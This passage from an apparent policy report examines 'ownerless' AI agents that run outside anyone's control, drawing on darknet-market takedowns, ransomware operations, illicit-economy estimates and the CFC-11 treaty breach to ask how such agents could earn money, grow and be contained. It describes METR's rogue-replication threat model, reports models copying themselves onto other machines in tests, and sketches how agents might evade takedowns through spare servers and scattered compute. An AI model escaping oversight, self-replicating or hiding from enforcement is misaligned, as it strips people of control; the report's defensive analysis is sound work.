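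A user's chance of arrest still seems low. Archetyp alone had more than 600,000 users, or about 1,700 for each arrest in the whole operation, although many were probably inactive or made only small purchases. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2026 that criminals were still quickly replacing closed markets and that the trade was splitting into sites that each specialize in one kind of crime.

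Arrests may also affect people whom the police never catch. *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2024) examines Silk Road 2 after a major dealer's arrest, using Agora and Evolution for comparison. Transactions per vendor fell by 39% and the number of remaining vendors by 56%, according to INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web*. Small vendors reacted most strongly, and the effect extended to people outside the country of the arrest.

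These figures may overstate the effect on the drug trade as a whole. If a vendor left Silk Road 2 for Agora, sales would fall on the first market and rise on the second, so the gap between them would widen even if nobody stopped selling drugs. Still, the study suggests that arresting one well-known vendor can disrupt a market that remains online.

### How ransomware works

Most large ransomware gangs operate like franchises. Developers write the software that encrypts victims' files and run the websites for negotiating and receiving payments. Hackers called *affiliates* use the software to attack victims and pay the developers a share of each ransom. Affiliates often also steal data and threaten to publish it, as OCCRP's *International Operation Targets Notorious LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024) describes. At LockBit, for several years the largest of these gangs, the developers' share was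 20%, according to Trend Micro's *Auswirkungen der Operation Cronos auf LockBit* ("Effects of Operation Cronos on LockBit").

Hackers called *initial access brokers* break into company networks and sell the access to affiliates. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that these brokers received about $14 million in 2025, The Record reported. The average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, partly because AI and large collections of stolen passwords made it easier to supply. Arresting one broker is therefore unlikely to leave affiliates short of targets.

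The business depends on affiliates trusting the developers to pay them, and on victims trusting that paying will get their files back or keep their data private.

### The LockBit operation

LockBit was responsible for between a quarter and a third of all ransomware attacks in 2023, according to Trend Micro. The US Justice Department counted more than 2,000 victims and $120 million in ransoms over four years. On February 19, 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and police from other countries took over the gang's websites in Operation Cronos.

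In the operation against the ransomware group LockBit, police disabled 28 servers and Stealbit, a program affiliates used to copy victims' data. Hogan Lovells' *National Crime Agency disrupts LockBit's enterprise* reports that they also obtained LockBit's source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys, which could help victims recover files without paying. Police arrested two suspects in Poland and Ukraine and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Law Enforcers Takedown LockBit* (2024).

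The NCA then set out to embarrass the gang. It took over the "leak site" where LockBit had published data from victims who refused to pay, and used it to publish information about LockBit. Affiliates who logged in to their portal found a message from the police, who now had everything on LockBit's servers (NetSec.News' *LockBit Ransomware Operation Disrupted by Law Enforcement; Decryptor Released*). Investigators identified 194 affiliates, according to *LockBit Operation Cronos takedown 2024* (2026). The United States offered rewards of up to $15 million for information about the gang.

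The most damaging discovery may have been that LockBit still had data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. Any victim's lawyer could now argue that paying for deletion was a waste of money.

Losing its servers interrupted LockBit only briefly, and it had a new leak site running within a week. In May 2024 the British, American and Australian governments named its leader as Dmitry Khoroshev and imposed sanctions on him, which made it legally risky to pay LockBit. Khoroshev was in Russia, where those countries' police could not arrest him.

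A year after the operation, Tim Mitchell of the security company Secureworks told Computer Weekly that LockBit's affiliates had moved to other schemes or begun to work independently. They had lost confidence in the group but had not necessarily given up crime. LockBit released a new version of its software in September 2025.

### The collapse of ALPHV

ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, was one of LockBit's main rivals. In December 2023 the FBI seized its websites and offered hundreds of victims a tool to unlock their files, but ALPHV kept operating. In February 2024 one of its affiliates attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. Change Healthcare's parent company paid a ransom of about $22 million.

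The affiliate then complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV's developers had kept all the money. ALPHV had survived an FBI seizure, but in early March its developers shut it down in an exit scam. They displayed a fake police notice on their website to make it look as if the authorities were responsible.

The timing could mean that the FBI's action had already made the developers want to leave, or that they wanted to keep the full $22 million. In either case, the people who carried out the attacks were still free to join another gang. The affiliate also said it still had the stolen data, so the victim could not rely on the deal it had paid for.

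### Did ransom payments fall?

Chainalysis estimates that ransomware payments fell from more than $1.1 billion in 2023 to $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. The first fall coincided with the disruption of LockBit and the collapse of ALPHV, but the figures don't show how much of it was due to these events rather than other causes, such as better backups.

The latest fall in ransomware payments may not be real. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million as it identified more payments. A similar revision would raise the 2025 figure to about $900 million, which would eliminate the decline.

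Victims have nevertheless become much less willing to pay. The share who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures cover the same set of victims, the number who paid fell by about a third. The median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000, which largely made up for the drop in payers. Criminals may exaggerate their number of victims, which would make the share who pay look lower than it is.

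Payments therefore did not rise with the number of attacks. AI agents could make attacks cheaper, but extra attacks bring in little money if most victims refuse to pay. Still, the rise in the median payment suggests that attackers can profit from the minority who pay.

### What would work on an ownerless agent?

A gang that loses its servers still has people who can rent new ones, but an agent with only one server and no copies elsewhere would stop. An agent that had set up a second server beforehand could continue, like the vendors who already had accounts on two markets when Onymous began.

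Arrests would lose most of their value against ownerless AI agents. The arrest of the Silk Road 2 dealer apparently influenced hundreds of people because each could imagine being next. Removing one agent would not deter the others unless they could learn of the removal and their objectives gave them a reason to avoid being removed too. Police could still arrest people who knowingly launch such agents or supply them.

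Whether police could exploit distrust depends on how the agent earns its money. An agent that sells goods or services on a darknet market needs good ratings, and exposing its account would force it to start again, as the Hansa operation forced some human vendors to. This would probably be a smaller setback for an agent than for a person, because an agent could build up several accounts at once. An agent that mines cryptocurrency on hijacked computers has no customers and no reputation to damage.

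An unknown extortion agent would be more vulnerable, because it would have no record of restoring victims' files. Publishing evidence that attackers keep stolen data, as the NCA did, could discourage victims from paying even if nobody knows who or what is behind an attack. Giving victims decryption keys would also work against an agent, though police would first need to find where it stores them.

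The Hansa method might work best against agents that buy from strangers. An ownerless agent may need to rent servers, buy access to models or obtain stolen passwords, and police could secretly run a service that sells them. Symantec's decoy captured the mining agent's instructions in much the same way. If an agent rented a server from the police, the police could copy the agent's files and perhaps take its money, unless it kept its keys in sealed hardware elsewhere. However, the Hansa operation also alarmed vendors who had not yet been harmed, while a decoy might catch one agent without changing how others behave.

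## How much economic weight could these actors gain?

Criminal organizations probably take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but there is no evidence yet that ownerless agents earn a significant amount. But even a small share of the revenue from online crime could pay for many agents. At $1 an hour each, 1% of the cryptocurrency that fraudsters received in 2025 would keep about 40,000 agents running around the clock. These agents would still be a tiny part of the world economy, and much of their work would not be good enough to sell.

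### The shadow economy as a gauge

The *shadow economy* is mostly lawful work and trade that people hide from the authorities to avoid tax or regulation, such as a builder's undeclared cash jobs. It is a useful first gauge because it shows how much economic activity can escape the rules while governments keep functioning. In *Shadow Economies Around the World*, Medina and Schneider (2018) estimated that it averaged 31.9% of GDP across 158 countries from 1991 to 2015, ranging from 7.2% in Switzerland to 62.3% in Bolivia.

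The 31.9% is an average across countries. The shadow economy's share of world output would be lower, because rich countries tend to have small shadow economies.

Since people hide this activity, Medina and Schneider infer its size from its visible causes and signs. Possible causes include high taxes, unemployment and weak courts. Possible signs include heavy use of cash and a small official workforce. The method is called MIMIC, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes", and in its simplest form it has two equations:

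η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

yⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ

Here η is the hidden size of the shadow economy, each x is a cause and each y is a sign. The γs measure how strongly each cause affects η, and the λs measure how strongly η affects each sign. ζ and ε stand for everything the model leaves out. A computer estimates the γs and λs from how the causes and signs vary together.

These equations produce only an index, because doubling η and halving every λ would fit the signs equally well. To turn the index into a percentage of GDP, researchers need an estimate from another method for at least one year. If the index rises by a fifth over ten years, an outside estimate of 10% of GDP for the first year gives 12% for the last year, while an estimate of 20% gives 24%.

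The econometrician Trevor Breusch examined the MIMIC method and three studies that used it in *Estimating the Underground Economy using MIMIC Models*. He looked at how researchers prepared their data and calibrated their results, called the method "subjective and pliable in practice", and concluded that it was unsuitable for estimating the size of the underground economy. Dell'Anno and Schneider, whose work was among the three studies, defended the method in *Estimating the underground economy by using MIMIC models*.

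The method has since changed. *A Comparison of Different Methods* identifies a double-counting problem and finds that a corrected version comes quite close to recent survey results. In *Shedding Light on the Shadow Economy*, Medina and Schneider (2020) modified their model in response to criticism and extended the data to 2017 for 157 countries. They tested the model with satellite images of lights at night, a measure of economic activity that does not depend on official GDP, and compared their estimates with figures from 23 national statistical offices, with similar results.

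This agreement is reassuring, but statistical offices also have to estimate what people hide. *Estimating the Size of the Shadow Economy* (2016) accepts that no ideal method exists. The estimates show that hidden work is a substantial part of many economies, but they are too rough to support a figure as precise as 31.9%.

### What criminals take in

The *illicit economy* consists of trade and income that are themselves criminal, such as drug sales, fraud and extortion. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives a widely used estimate of its size. It combined earlier studies and put all criminal proceeds in 2009 at about $2.1 trillion, or 3.6% of world GDP, with a range of 2.3–5.5%. About $1.6 trillion of this was available for laundering through the financial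 system.

Cross-border organized crime accounted for about $870 billion of the total, and drugs for roughly half of that. These figures are old and depend on studies that covered different crimes in different ways. Pietschmann and Walker advise treating them with caution.

Even so, criminal groups have much more money than any known AI agent, and the authorities take little of it. Pietschmann and Walker estimate that governments seize or freeze well under 1% of the criminal proceeds that pass through the financial system, probably about 0.2%.

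How much influence money brings depends on the size of the economy or market it enters. In one model of the cocaine trade, about $6 billion a year in net laundering flows reaches the Caribbean. That is small by world standards but equals about 2.3% of the region's GDP. An AI agent or criminal group could likewise matter in a small economy or a narrow market long before it mattered to the world economy.

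### Two totals for cryptocurrency crime

Cryptocurrency crime is a closer comparison for agents, because an agent can control a wallet but would need help to handle cash. The blockchain analysis companies Chainalysis and TRM Labs publish the main totals. They identify wallets that belong to criminals or sanctioned organizations and add up what those wallets receive. Chainalysis counted at least $154 billion for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026). TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gives $158 billion. Both totals are records, but they amount to about 1% of all cryptocurrency transactions by value.

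Sanctioned entities received $104 billion of Chainalysis's total, Asia Times reported, so most of this money is not criminal income in the usual sense. Much of the activity involved A7A5, a ruble stablecoin that Russia launched in February 2025. *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto* (Garcia, 2026) reports that A7A5 handled about $93 billion in less than a year. A company that receives A7A5 for its exports has to supply goods in return, and the same coins can change hands many times. TRM Labs found that about 34% of A7A5's trading volume was probably fake, apparently to make the coin look more popular.

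Excluding sanctioned entities leaves about $50 billion of Chainalysis's total and about $65 billion of TRM Labs' total. These smaller figures are more relevant here because much of the sanctioned money serves states, which could sign an agreement.

Chainalysis and TRM Labs differ more on particular crimes than on the totals. The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* reports that Chainalysis puts scam receipts at $14–17 billion. TRM Labs, which combines wallets it has confirmed with addresses that victims report, puts fraud at about $35 billion. For Chinese-language laundering networks, Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports a Chainalysis figure of $16.1 billion. TRM Labs' figure is more than $100 billion, but it includes escrow services.

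Both companies also revise their totals upward as they identify more wallets:

- Chainalysis raised its figure for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, according to its own *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).
- It raised its figure for 2024 from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion, the revised number that Torpey, in *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*, gives.
- TRM Labs first put 2023 at $34.8 billion and later at more than $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. Its 2026 report gives $73.3 billion.

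New sanctions have a similar effect because they can turn a company's ordinary receipts into illicit ones. TRM Labs attributes the 2025 jump in sanctions-related money largely to new sanctions on big organizations and better identification of their wallets. The jump is therefore poor evidence that crime more than doubled in a year.

The totals also leave a lot out. Both companies generally exclude crimes such as ordinary drug dealing, where cryptocurrency is only used to pay or to launder the proceeds, and they can also miss wallets. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) describes an academic test of Chainalysis's data on three criminal services. The company had identified 95% of the sampled addresses for one darknet market and 79% for Hansa, the market that Dutch police secretly ran, but only 25% for BestMixer, a service designed to hide where money came from. Chainalysis almost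 never wrongly labeled an address as criminal.

Transparency International U.S. (2026) calls these private estimates "directional rather than definitive", which seems right for the totals. Large thefts are easier to count because the victim is usually a company and the missing money is visible on the blockchain. TRM Labs found that hackers stole $2.87 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, of which North Korea took $1.92 billion. All other hackers together took less than $1 billion, so an agent that turned to such theft would be competing for a fairly small amount of money.

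### Why "trillions" in losses are not trillions in income

Some estimates put the cost of cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year, but they usually count harm to victims rather than criminals' income. They are therefore a poor guide to how many AI agents criminals could pay for. Many also rely on surveys that measure the harm badly.

Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain why surveys can misstate cybercrime losses. A few victims suffer most of the losses, so a sample that represents the population well can still represent the losses badly. Also, nobody checks the losses that respondents report. If a survey of 1,000 people stands for 200 million adults, one person who reports losing $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate, whether or not the answer is true. Florêncio and Herley found that in most surveys a few very large answers dominate the result,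 and that one or two can account for more than half of it.

Even an accurate figure for harm would not measure what criminals earn. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues) separates the direct costs of a crime from its indirect costs and from spending on defense. In its example, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. Using the second figure to estimate the criminals' income would overstate it by a factor of several hundred.

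Co-author Clayton (2020) summarized the 2012 results per person. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars, older frauds that had moved online cost tens of dollars, and new kinds of cybercrime cost about 10 cents, but people spent about $100 each on defense. Clayton said a 2019 update produced much the same result. That update, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, also found that about half of all property crime now takes place online.

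Today's AI agents may have changed the balance since both papers were written, but the gap between harm and income will probably remain. For example, an agent that encrypts a hospital's files could cause great damage and receive no money.

### How many agents would the money buy?

Running an agent around the clock at $1 an hour costs $8,760 a year, so an annual income of $1 billion would pay for about 114,000 agents. The table applies the same price to several of the totals above and to Chainalysis's estimates of ransomware payments.

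| Source of money | Yearly total | Agents if all of it paid for AI | Agents if 1% of it paid for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware payments, 2025 | $820 million | 94,000 | 940 |
| Cryptocurrency hacks, leaving out North Korea, 2025 | about $950 million | 108,000 | 1,100 |
| Cryptocurrency fraud, 2025 (TRM Labs) | about $35 billion | 4 million | 40,000 |
| Cross-border organized crime, 2009 | about $870 billion | 99 million | 990,000 |
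| All criminal proceeds, 2009 | about $2.1 trillion | 240 million | 2.4 million |

The last column is more realistic, although even 1% of a market would be a lot for a newcomer. The bottom two rows include crimes such as drug trafficking, where most of the income pays for work that agents can't do. The table also assumes that the agents have no other costs, so its figures are upper limits at this price. It doesn't show whether each agent would cover its own costs.

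The price of $1 an hour is reasonable for a small or efficient model but too low for the best ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network cost about $11 an hour. At that price, $1 billion would keep only about 10,500 agents running for a year. But if the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, then a year from now $1 billion could pay for about 1.5 million agents as capable as today's $1-an-hour ones.

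The number of agents that could run also depends on how many GPUs are available to rent. The small Qwen3.6-27B model runs on a single GPU that rents for $1–2 an hour. If each of 114,000 agents had its own GPU, $1 billion would cover only half of them for a year at $2 an hour. In practice, one GPU can often serve several agents at once.

The world's supply of computing does not seem to be the main obstacle. Epoch AI's estimate of up to 2 billion agents on cheap models implies enough capacity for 114,000 agents many thousands of times over. But a customer renting $1 billion of computing a year would be conspicuous, so it would have to spread its orders over many suppliers or accounts. Companies with urgent work might also outbid it.

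The quality of the work is a more serious limit. A billion dollars would buy a billion hours of an agent's time, about as many as 500,000 full-time employees work in a year. But the best agent completes only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index* to a professional standard. If only a fifth of the billion hours were useful, they would be closer to the work of 100,000 people. This comparison is crude because agents do some tasks much faster than people and fail completely at others. The cheapest agents would also do worse than the best one.

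### METR's estimate from 2024

In November 2024, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, described a threat model for "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, acquire computing power and multiply. METR treated email scams against businesses as one possible source of income. It saw no decisive barrier to the agents reaching a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of people.

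The low end of that range now looks affordable. A thousand agents at $1 an hour would cost $8.8 million a year. A million would cost $8.8 billion, about three times the value of the cryptocurrency hackers stole in 2025 and a quarter of TRM Labs' total for fraud. An agent population could reach a million only if it took over a large part of online crime, found substantial lawful income, stole its computing power or waited for prices to fall.

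In tests since then, several models have installed working copies of themselves on other machines, and running costs have fallen sharply. The evidence on income has improved less, and no one has documented a population of agents that earns enough to pay for its own growth.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from agents that AI companies use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. An agent that went rogue inside one of these companies could use the company's own chips and would need no income, so its economic weight would be a poor guide to the harm it could do.

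### Spending and reinvesting

The hidden economies are an imperfect guide to how much weight ownerless agents could gain, because hidden economies are run by people. Most of the shadow economy is ordinary work. A builder who doesn't declare his income still pays rent, buys food in shops and may use public schools and hospitals. Much of the hidden income returns to the lawful economy, and the builder has reasons to want that economy to do well. An ownerless agent would also buy from lawful suppliers, but it would need little from them except computing, electricity and access to models.

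Criminals spend much of their income on themselves too, though the share depends on their place in the business. Pietschmann and Walker estimate that about 92% of wholesale cocaine profits were available for laundering in 2009, compared with 46% of retail profits. Street dealers presumably spend much of what they make on living costs. Not all laundered money goes into expanding the business, since a trafficker may use it to buy a house. Still, the UNODC report finds that traffickers reinvest significant amounts in the drug trade.

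An agent has no expenses beyond the cost of running it, so it could reinvest all of its profit. Suppose an agent and a criminal group each make a 20% annual return on their money. If the agent reinvests all of its profit and the group reinvests half, after ten years the agent will have about 6.2 times its original money and the group about 2.6 times.

That advantage lasts only while the agent can find more work that pays equally well. A scam that makes money for 100 agents may not make money for 100,000, because the agents would compete for the same victims and give banks and police more reason to respond.

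## How much non-compliance can an agreement absorb?

A delegation agreement that aims to preserve human influence over the economy and the state could probably tolerate a small group of outsiders, as long as the group does not keep growing faster than everyone else. If the agreement aims to prevent a single catastrophic act, one outsider could be enough to defeat it. The case of CFC-11, a banned gas that hidden factories in China started making again, suggests that a treaty can survive several years of cheating. But scientists could measure that gas in the air, and AI leaves no trace that is as easy to measure.

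### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

How much cheating matters depends on how individual efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett (2007), in *Why cooperate?*, distinguishes three kinds of goal:

- Aggregate efforts depend on what everyone does in total. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an example.
- Weakest links depend on whoever does least. A disease that still circulates in one country can spread back to all the others.
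- Single best efforts need only one capable actor or a small group, as with deflecting an asteroid.

Suppose 100 countries each contribute one unit of effort, and then one country stops. The total falls from 100 to 99, the lowest contribution falls from 1 to 0, and the highest stays at 1. One non-compliant country therefore does little damage to a goal that depends on the total (an aggregate goal) but ruins one that depends on the lowest contribution (a weakest-link goal).

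The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear is mostly an aggregate problem. If 1% of firms replaced all their workers with AI, the other 99% would still need people. A catastrophic act, such as an AI agent helping someone release a dangerous virus, is closer to a weakest-link problem, because one careless or malicious outsider can cause it even if every signatory is careful.

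The number of outsiders still matters. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) discusses "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution has the most effect but larger ones still help. Suppose 1,000 outsiders each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, in a year and 63% over ten years. With 100 outsiders, it would be about 1% in a year and 9.5% over ten years. These figures are invented, but they show why an agreement could be worth having even if it left some outsiders free.

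One defender's best effort could make up for some of the missing restraint. If a company fixes a flaw in widely used software, the fix protects everyone who installs it. However, finding flaws before attackers do may require the kind of AI use the agreement limits, so defenders would have good grounds to ask for an exemption.

### If outsiders grow faster

Even for an aggregate goal, a small group matters if it does not stay small. Suppose outsiders hold 1% of the economy and grow 20% a year relative to everyone else. If the rest of the economy grows 3%, the outsiders grow 23.6%. The ratio of their share, s, to everyone else's is multiplied by 1.2 each year, so after t years:

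s/(1 − s) = (0.01/0.99) × 1.2ᵗ

They reach 10% of the economy after about 13 years and half after about 25. The result is very sensitive to relative growth:

| Growth relative to everyone else | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | Never |
| 5% | 49 | 94 |
| 10% | 25 | 48 |
| 20% | 13 | 25 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 |

The starting share matters less. At 20% relative growth, outsiders who begin with 0.1% of the economy instead of 1% need only about 13 more years to reach half. Starting at 1% is a generous assumption for ownerless agents alone, but it makes more sense for a group that includes criminal organizations using AI.

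A group is unlikely to keep a 20% advantage for 25 years, because its best opportunities run out. If the advantage shrank by a tenth each year, to 18%, then 16.2% and so on, the outsiders' share would level off at a little over 6%.

Authorities could also cancel a 20% advantage by confiscating a sixth of the outsiders' wealth every year, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. Pietschmann and Walker's figure for seizures of criminal money is about 0.2%. It measures seizures from flows of money rather than from wealth, but it is so low that confiscation would have to become far more effective to hold outsiders back by itself.

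### What could keep relative growth near zero

Exclusion from lawful institutions would probably do more. An outsider without access to courts or banks would struggle to borrow, like the illegal businesses Reuter studied, so it would have to finance growth from its own profits. If it could not own land, it would have to rent computing from someone who could raise the price or end the lease. It would also lose government contracts unless it could hide behind a front company.

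Unrestricted AI has the opposite effect because it cuts costs. Imagine a job for which a signatory firm charges $100 and makes no unusual profit. An outsider can do it for $60 in AI costs, but the customer will pay only $80 because they would be unable to sue. Frozen payments and forced moves between servers cost the outsider another $15, which leaves $5 to reinvest. If its AI costs then fall to $30 and nothing else changes, it has $35 to reinvest.

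Signatories would also benefit from cheaper AI, up to the agreed limit. Outsiders' advantage comes from what the limit forbids, so a stricter agreement gives them more to gain by ignoring it and needs stronger exclusion.

Hidden economies have long coexisted with lawful ones without overtaking them, which suggests that exclusion works quite well. But this history would be a less reliable guide if outsiders had better technology than their lawful competitors, which a builder who hides income from the tax office usually doesn't. Exclusion is weakest in online crime, where an outsider doesn't need courts or a lease.

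### The return of CFC-11

Manufacturers used CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that every country has ratified, required production to end by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. Instead, emissions started to rise in 2013.

The evidence came from two networks that measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites, according to NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021). NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, runs one of them. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) describes two clues. The concentration had been falling by 0.8% a year, but fell by only 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018. The difference between the northern and southern hemispheres also grew, which suggested a source in the north. Scientists published the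 discovery in May 2018, about five years after emissions began to rise.

Stations in South Korea and Japan then helped to locate part of the source. Researchers used wind data to trace polluted air back to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| Period | Worldwide emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
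| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Elevated years, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Chipperfield and colleagues attribute about 60% of the global increase to eastern China, give or take 40 percentage points. Nobody has identified the other sources, because few stations cover the rest of Asia, Africa and South America.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* that the roles of old stocks and new production are still disputed. There is strong evidence that new production played a part in China. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material, and of a gas that factories usually make alongside CFC-11 changed in a similar way there, and inspectors found hidden factories.

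The motive was probably cost. Tighter building standards and limits on a substitute chemical had pushed up the substitute's price (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, bought and tested samples and gathered evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces were using CFC-11 (EIA 2018, *Blowing It*). China closely inspected its roughly 50 producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, but the foam industry consisted of many small firms. Inspectors could find the gas only by testing the liquid mixtures used to make foam, and they had no reason to expect it.

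### How the breach ended

China first dismissed EIA's report as "baseless accusations", then launched a national crackdown. Inspectors checked 1,172 companies in 2018 and found CFC-11 at only ten. EIA thought the inspections were missing unregistered producers, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*.

In UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), the Chinese government reported that authorities had destroyed three hidden factories, one of them behind a seafood workshop, and found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11. They fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000). Ten lawful chemical producers set up a hotline and offered informers up to 500,000 yuan, more than twice the average fine.

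These seizures amounted to less than 0.2% of one year's hidden production, which *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates at 25,000–100,000 tonnes a year. Yet global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019. Montzka and colleagues think stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably responsible. If so, enforcement must have worked mostly by deterring producers that inspectors never found.

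Given the timing, the decline in production may have had other causes. NOAA's data suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017–2018, perhaps before the discovery became public. Officials did not begin continuously supervising all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride as a by-product until June 2019. That supervision may have helped keep production down, but it cannot have started the decline.

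The damage was small because the breach was short. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the breach will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4–1.3 years globally and 0.5–3.1 years over Antarctica. Later measurements are encouraging. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (2026) finds that emissions of CFC-12, which is usually made alongside CFC-11, have kept falling.

However, detection does not always lead to a solution. HFC-23 is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. In *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), the treaty's scientific panel found that emissions in 2023 were at least 11,000 tonnes higher than reports could explain.

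### Does AI leave a comparable trace?

CFC-11 is unusually easy to monitor. It has no significant natural source, it lasts for decades, and winds spread it around the world. Scientists can therefore estimate total emissions from measurements at a few stations, including emissions from factories nobody knows about.

AI leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and the closest thing to physical evidence of it is the hardware it runs on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, inspections, and equipment suppliers' records to find hidden data centers. Computing spread across many small sites would be harder to find, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still help.

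Finding a data center does not show what its computers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that measuring a whole site's power use fails if other demanding work is done there, and proposes separate data centers for AI. Even separate data centers would not distinguish a permitted agent from an ownerless one renting the machine next to it. A worm running on hijacked household devices would be even harder to detect from outside.

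Chip records could provide the closest parallel to the CFC-11 case, because investigators could compare the number of chips sold with the number owners declare. A large gap would reveal missing computing power, but a small group renting declared chips would not create one.

A delay in detection matters more for some harms than for others. If outsiders started with 1% of the economy and grew 20% a year relative to everyone else, they would have only about 2.4% after five years unnoticed. But a five-year delay could be far too long if the harm is a catastrophic act.

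### The case for tolerating the remainder

The best argument for tolerating some non-compliance is that an agreement can preserve most human influence without controlling everyone. If firms and governments that employ people make up 95% of the economy, workers and voters still have considerable bargaining power. Outsiders would have to pay more for almost everything except AI, and lawful competitors would have a reason to report them, as China's chemical producers did. Signatories could respond if the outsiders' share began to rise.

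The ozone treaty also survived. Yang reports that its members responded to the breach by looking for gaps in their monitoring and discussing tighter licensing. They later approved $400,000 to assess possible sites for new monitoring stations.

This argument is much weaker for catastrophic risks. It also assumes that a government can reach the outsiders. China could demolish factories and had a reputation to protect, but an ownerless agent might have copies in several countries and no reputation to lose.

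### Why fear could undo the agreement anyway

Signatories will act on what they expect outsiders to do, and without good measurements they may expect the worst. A state might also suspect that a supposedly independent criminal group is working for a rival, especially since some of the attackers using AI in autumn 2026 were aligned with states. Police and armed forces would then ask for exemptions to keep up. Each exemption could seem reasonable, but together they would give AI some of the government work that the agreement was meant to reserve for humans.

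The problem of non-compliance resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by breaking a rule that would benefit them all. Barrett (1999) points out that in a single round, with no central authority, the players fail to achieve the common good. States that deal with one another repeatedly can threaten to retaliate, but that threat does little to deter outsiders who never joined the agreement. If signatories respond by delegating more to AI, they reduce the outsiders' advantage but also cause the harm they wanted to prevent.

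The CFC-11 case offers some evidence for this fear. Samoa warned that cheating by large producers would waste the efforts of small island states. Japan said it might struggle to keep paying into the fund that helps developing countries comply. Both were reacting to a breach inside a major producing country, though, and Yang describes no country that relaxed its own controls in response. The temptation to relax them would probably be stronger with AI, because a state that fell behind could lose military and economic power.

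In the early years, governments' fear of outsiders is probably a greater danger to an aggregate goal than the outsiders are. Outsiders need years of rapid growth to matter, while a worried government can relax its limits at once. Signatories could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance how much measured growth by outsiders would justify an exemption, and by giving each exemption an expiry date.

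## Can controls on computing, payments and identity shut them out?

Controls on computing, payments and identity could make ownerless agents rarer and poorer, but probably could not keep all of them out. An agent has to rent machines, get access to a model and pay for both. A supplier could refuse to serve it at each step, but the agent needs only one willing supplier of each kind. Criminal groups are more vulnerable because their members eventually want ordinary money, while an agent can earn cryptocurrency and spend it on computing without ever converting it.

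Governments usually look for a *choke point*, a supplier or intermediary that they can regulate and that an actor cannot easily do without. The main tool there is an *identity check*, which requires a supplier to establish who its customer is. Banks call this "know your customer".

### Identity checks for cloud customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) suggested that companies that rent out large amounts of computing power should check their customers' identities. A provider would ask for proof of incorporation and the purpose of the work, and share information with other providers to catch customers who dodge the checks.

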